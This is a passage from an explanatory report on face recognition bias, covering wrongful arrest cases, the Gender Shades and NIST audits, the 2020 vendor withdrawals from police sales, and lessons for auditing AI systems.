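Detroit's settlement and an Indiana law come closest to such a rule. Both forbid an arrest based only on a search result followed by a photo line-up. At least eight of the ACLU's 15 cases involved a line-up, so this restriction could have prevented many of them if the police had followed it. Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana restrict police use of face recognition in other ways, and at least 20 jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have banned police use. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced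 a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet requires algorithms that NIST has evaluated, with a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but leaves the percentage blank for each police department to fill in. The policy doesn't specify a false match rate, so a department could meet the accuracy standard with an algorithm that rarely misses a true match but often mistakes one person for another within one demographic group.

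In the most important recent court decision, also from Kentucky, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused on 6 November 2026 to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence. Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which quotes Reuters. He also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violate clearly established rights.

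Detective Kilmer was looking for a man who had tried to cash a fake cheque. According to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), a face recognition search returned two different men, and Kilmer chose Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. Florence's policy treated such results only as leads. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

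Osorio claims that Kilmer relied on the software alone. In Woodruff's case, the victim also picked Woodruff from a line-up. The ACLU (2024) argued in a supporting brief that the search had tainted that choice, but Woodruff's lawyer declined to adopt the argument. Judge Levy found the ACLU's concerns about the technology compelling but did not decide whether the search had tainted the choice. The Kentucky ruling does not settle that question either, so police can still argue that a witness who picks the lookalike the software found has corroborated the match.

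## What outside audits changed, and by what routes

After a test is published, the software changes only if the company decides to change it. Bad publicity, results its engineers can use, a rival's better place in a public ranking, customers who demand better figures, or a law can push the company to do so. There is some evidence for each route, but in every case something else could explain at least part of the change.

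### Bad publicity

Gender Shades is the clearest case of an outside audit leading to change, since IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced new versions of their software. Microsoft set up a committee on AI ethics within two months of the audit's release, and IBM published a set of principles within four months.

The main rival explanation is that deep learning was improving all face software at the time. According to FAS, recognition errors in NIST's tests have halved about every two years over several decades. At that pace, Microsoft's improvement on darker-skinned women would have taken more than seven years, Megvii's about six and IBM's about two. The companies took 15 months or less. This comparison is rough, because gender classification is a different task and may have been improving faster. But general progress looks like a poor explanation for Microsoft's and Megvii's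 improvements, and a fairly good one for IBM's.

Megvii's case fits poorly with the explanation that audits led to improvements through publicity. The company made one of the two largest improvements but said almost nothing in the English-language press. It may have responded in Chinese media, or its engineers may have just used the audit results.

Publicity also fades. Consumer Reports quoted the objection that "self-regulation by public shaming is not a long-term strategy", and shaming puts little pressure on a supplier the public has never heard of.

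### Results that engineers can use

By 2019, NIST had been giving developers results by demographic group for two years. Yet Grother and colleagues admitted that "a prime incentive" in NIST's tests was still to reduce false negatives overall.

The best evidence that the figures have helped comes from Brendan Klare, the chief scientist who disputes the size of NIST's ratios. He told FAS that NIST's evaluations had helped his company identify some differences between racial groups and take effective steps to reduce them. He gave no before-and-after error rates, and he was describing his own company's product. Still, he had no obvious reason to credit an outside test if his engineers had found those differences themselves.

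Some other companies may have found the problem without NIST. Idemia explained its method at a conference in November 2018, more than a year before NIST's large public study, although NIST's regular reports already included some demographic results. SenseTime's algorithms went through the same tests, but their accuracy gaps between demographic groups grew. The test results seem to help companies that already want to narrow these gaps, but not to motivate the others.

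### Competition on a public ranking

Companies care enough about NIST's rankings to advertise their places in them. But the main rankings compare missed matches at a set false match rate, so a developer can reach the top even if its algorithm still matches strangers in some groups far too often. Consistent with that incentive, missed matches have fallen severalfold since 2019, while the most accurate algorithm in the March 2025 table still had a wide gap in false matches between regions.

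After NIST published figures for fairness, Idemia and Paravision began to advertise those too. This suggests that a ranking can change what companies compete on, though each company could choose the measure that made it look best.

Missed matches might have fallen as fast without any ranking, because better networks and more training photos would still have helped. The long-term trend comes from NIST's own tests, so there is no record of an untested industry to compare it with.

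### Buyers and lawmakers

Britain has the best example of a buyer reacting to a test. After the National Physical Laboratory found large differences in false positives between demographic groups in the police database's software, the Home Office bought a new algorithm. But the old software was several versions out of date, and the department was building a new national matching service, so it might have switched anyway. Police chiefs also reversed an increase in the match threshold, which shows that buyers may value extra leads over equal error rates.

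In the United States, FAS calls government purchasing rules "a strong potential lever" because governments conduct criminal investigations and buy the software used in them. Such rules could require companies to enter NIST's tests and publish the results. This is a recommendation, not evidence that buyers' demands have already narrowed any company's accuracy gap.

Lawmakers noticed the audits. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited Gender Shades in letters to three federal agencies about face recognition. Raji and colleagues list several federal bills from 2019, and city restrictions in San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville. However, the cities acted during a wider campaign against police surveillance, whose supporters would have objected to accurate software too. Detroit's rule on arrests came from Robert Williams's lawsuit. These measures limited who could use the software and how, but did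 not require any developer to reduce its false matches for the worst-off group.

### The withdrawals of 2020

On 25 May 2020, a white police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the country. Between 8 and 11 June, three large companies announced that they were pulling back from face recognition.

IBM acted first, telling Congress that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). Two days later, Amazon barred police from using Rekognition for a year. Pisani (2020), in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, noted that the company did not explain its timing or say that it would stop working with federal clients such as the FBI. Amazon extended the pause indefinitely in May 2021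 (ACLU of Washington, 2021).

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on 11 June that the company would not sell facial recognition technology to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". Smith said the company was not selling it to them at the time (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition technology*), so the pledge affected only future sales.

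In *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, Access Now gave much of the credit for the halt to the audits and to years of pressure from civil society and investors. The timing suggests that the protests mattered more. Amazon had disputed the re-test of its gender classifier 17 months earlier and kept selling Rekognition to police. But the protests alone do not explain why the companies gave up face recognition in particular. The audits had made it a familiar example of biased technology, and the protests probably made it too damaging to keep defending.

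The protests can't fully explain IBM's retreat from facial recognition, because it began before them. Raji and colleagues record that in September 2019 IBM removed the technology from the public online service that developers used.

### Microsoft drops gender classification

In June 2022, Microsoft withdrew the gender classification feature that Gender Shades had tested. *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that the company's face service would stop guessing gender, age, emotional state, smiles, hair, facial hair and make-up. Microsoft closed these features to new customers on 21 June 2022 and let existing customers use them until 30 June 2023. It kept them for some uses that help disabled people, including its Seeing AI app.

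Microsoft said it removed gender classification because software that predicts sensitive attributes could lead to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. Poor accuracy does not explain the removal, since the company's classifier was right 99.94% of the time in the 2019 test on celebrity photos. For emotions, Microsoft added that experts did not agree on a definition and that the link between expression and feeling varied between regions and groups.

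Two years earlier, Raji and colleagues had made a similar argument about gender classification, warning that an audit can make a harmful task look respectable if it tests only whether the task works equally well for everybody. A classifier that allows only "male" and "female" excludes non-binary people even when it makes no errors by its developer's standards. Microsoft said it had consulted outside researchers but did not name them, so it is unclear whether this argument influenced the decision.

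### Does leaving the market count as improvement?

A vendor's withdrawal from police sales is progress for campaigners who want police to stop using face recognition. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the ACLU, welcomed the announcements, "as little and as late as it may be". But a withdrawal reduces false matches only if police search less or switch to a fairer product.

There was little sign of either. Clearview AI, Ayonix, Cognitec and iOmniscient told CNN (2020) that they would keep selling to police. Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements* reported a Georgetown University policy associate's remark that most police contracts belonged to companies people had never heard of. Smith had warned that the country would be no better served if responsible companies ceded the market to careless ones. The worry was reasonable, although he had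 an obvious interest in raising it. Cognitec's software later did very badly on Black women in the British database test. At least 12 of the 17 known wrongful arrests in the United States came after June 2020, although nobody knows how many there would have been if the three companies had stayed.

In 2023, three years after committing to back off "general purpose" facial recognition, IBM won a British government contract for a matching system that covers immigration, passports and police investigations. The contract was worth £54.7 million, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*. Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, called this a return to the market. According to WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's $70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023), IBM replied that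 the work was consistent with its 2020 commitment. That may be literally correct, since a system built for one customer need not be "general purpose", but police investigations were the use that had worried people in 2020.

Withdrawals can also put a product out of auditors' reach. Raji and colleagues point out that large customers may keep using software after it is withdrawn from public sale. They add that Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall after the company appeared in the 2019 re-test. In 2022, Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply for access to face recognition and explain their intended use. This may keep out abusive users, but auditors who could once sign up like any other developer now need Microsoft's approval.

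### Small tests and narrow tests

A company can also improve its score on a test without making its product much better for the public. Gender Shades used photos of about 271 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's improvement in that group came from classifying about 52 more of them correctly. A network could memorise that many photos if they had been in its training data.

The later celebrity test used different photos, and the gap in Microsoft's gender classifier came to a single photo out of 400, so the company had probably not just fitted its classifier to the politicians' portraits. But the celebrity photos came from a public collection, and Raji and colleagues expected companies to train on them eventually, which would make the test useless.

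The auditors' celebrity set was balanced by sex and skin tone but not by age. The lighter-skinned women were 32 on average, and the darker-skinned women were 37. This age difference, rather than skin tone, could explain some of the gap in how accurately Microsoft's software estimated the two groups' ages. A company could also shrink the gaps between the four groups defined by sex and skin tone while its software remained poor for older people in all of them.

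NIST's tests are much larger, but they cover only companies that choose to enter. FAS adds that NIST does not use the companies' own photo galleries. If a company has scraped billions of photos from the internet and has more or worse pictures of some groups, the resulting errors will not appear in NIST's figures.

### Harm to the people photographed

In January 2019, IBM tried to address the unequal accuracy that Gender Shades had exposed by releasing a dataset of a million Flickr photos called Diversity in Faces. This created a consent problem, because the photos' Creative Commons licences allowed others to reuse the photographers' work but did not provide consent from the people pictured.

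"Saving Face", the 2020 paper by Raji and colleagues, describes this as a conflict between representation and privacy. A fair test needs enough people from every group, so it uses a larger share of the photos of groups that have few in existing collections. The paper reports that in its own celebrity test, a photo of a Black person in the source collection was twice as likely to be chosen as a photo of a white person. Its counts suggest a ratio of about 11, because the test took 800 photos of each group from a source with about 339,000 photos of white people and 30,000 of Black people. Raji and colleagues may have counted something other than photos to reach the lower figure.

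The researchers would have preferred to ask permission but had no practical way to reach the celebrities. Letting people opt out would have helped little, because most would never have learned they were in the dataset. Each removal would also have made later results harder to compare with earlier ones.

Companies can do much more damage when they look for varied faces. The paper describes a start-up's deal with the government of Zimbabwe for access to millions of citizens' faces, through sources that included street cameras and a national database, without anyone asking those citizens. A more accurate product might also be used to watch them more closely, so the improvement could harm them without giving them any of the benefit.

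NIST avoids some of these problems by keeping its photos private. But the photos show visa applicants, travellers and people under arrest, who had little choice about being photographed.

### A campaign audit and a standing test

Gender Shades and NIST's programme have almost opposite strengths.

| | Gender Shades and its re-test | NIST's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Researchers use the service as ordinary customers | Companies choose to submit an algorithm |
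| What they test | The product on sale that day | A prototype, which may differ from the product |
| Photos | 1,270 people, with enough published detail to rebuild the set | Millions of people, kept secret from developers |
| Repetition | Twice in 15 months | Continuous, with new versions of the same companies' algorithms |
| Publicity | Named companies, a website, a video and press coverage | Long reports and online tables |

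A campaign audit can test a company's product against the company's wishes, as happened with Amazon. But the company can restrict access by raising its prices or closing the service, and researchers who break its terms of use may risk a claim under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

NIST's results are much harder to game because it tests algorithms on a large set of images that it keeps secret. It also repeats its tests, so outsiders can follow one company over several years. Its routine results get less attention, however. Companies that do well put out press releases, but those whose accuracy gaps between groups have grown have no reason to. Although NIST names everyone who enters, few newspaper readers will search a table of hundreds of algorithms for the worst ones.

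### Lessons for auditing other AI systems

Researchers have drawn on this history in arguments about how to test AI in general. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) credits academics, journalists, regulators, specialised law firms and other outsiders with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic harm, in fields from tenant screening to child welfare. On this view, the priority is to give outsiders a more secure role.

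The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that audits leave the people with the fewest resources to do most of the work of holding companies to account, risk entrenching the industry's power, and draw attention away from structural remedies. The evidence from face recognition only partly supports this view. The ACLU's test of Rekognition cost $12.33, and campaigners used the audits to argue for bans, which are a structural remedy. But Microsoft responded to the controversy by backing legislation that the ACLU thought would legitimise police use, so a company under criticism can still help to write the rules.

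Writers also disagree about what a good audit result should allow a company to do. Some early federal proposals would have made audit results a condition for approving face recognition. Raji and colleagues opposed this, arguing that an audit should "expose blind spots rather than validate performance". A good result cannot show that the product is safe, though a bad one can justify stopping a deployment. In 2026, FAS argued that governments should use purchasing rules to bring more companies into public testing. The two positions are compatible as long as the rules require a company to take the test and publish the result. They conflict if officials treat a pass as proof that the software is fit for police work, which is tempting for a buyer who wants a simple answer.

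Researchers also disagree about what outside auditors need to see. Gender Shades needed only the software's answers. "Saving Face" argued that auditors should also examine how a company gathers its data and designs its product. Accuracy scores would miss, for example, that about 75% of the celebrities Clarifai's software could name were white and 8% were Black, compared with an estimated 37% and 21% for Microsoft's. The paper pointed to studies in Australia and Malaysia, where companies paid more tax after auditors began to check their internal procedures as well as their final accounts. But outside researchers usually have to ask for such records, because they lack a tax inspector's legal power to demand them.

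More recent proposals, such as Canmetin and colleagues' 2025 call for data from real deployments, focus on the organisations that use the software rather than the developer. FAS wants police to publish how many searches they run, how many lead to arrests and how often the identification is wrong. It also suggests periodic independent audits of accuracy gaps between groups. Access to the model alone would not provide the police figures, because the police hold them and the developer may never see them.
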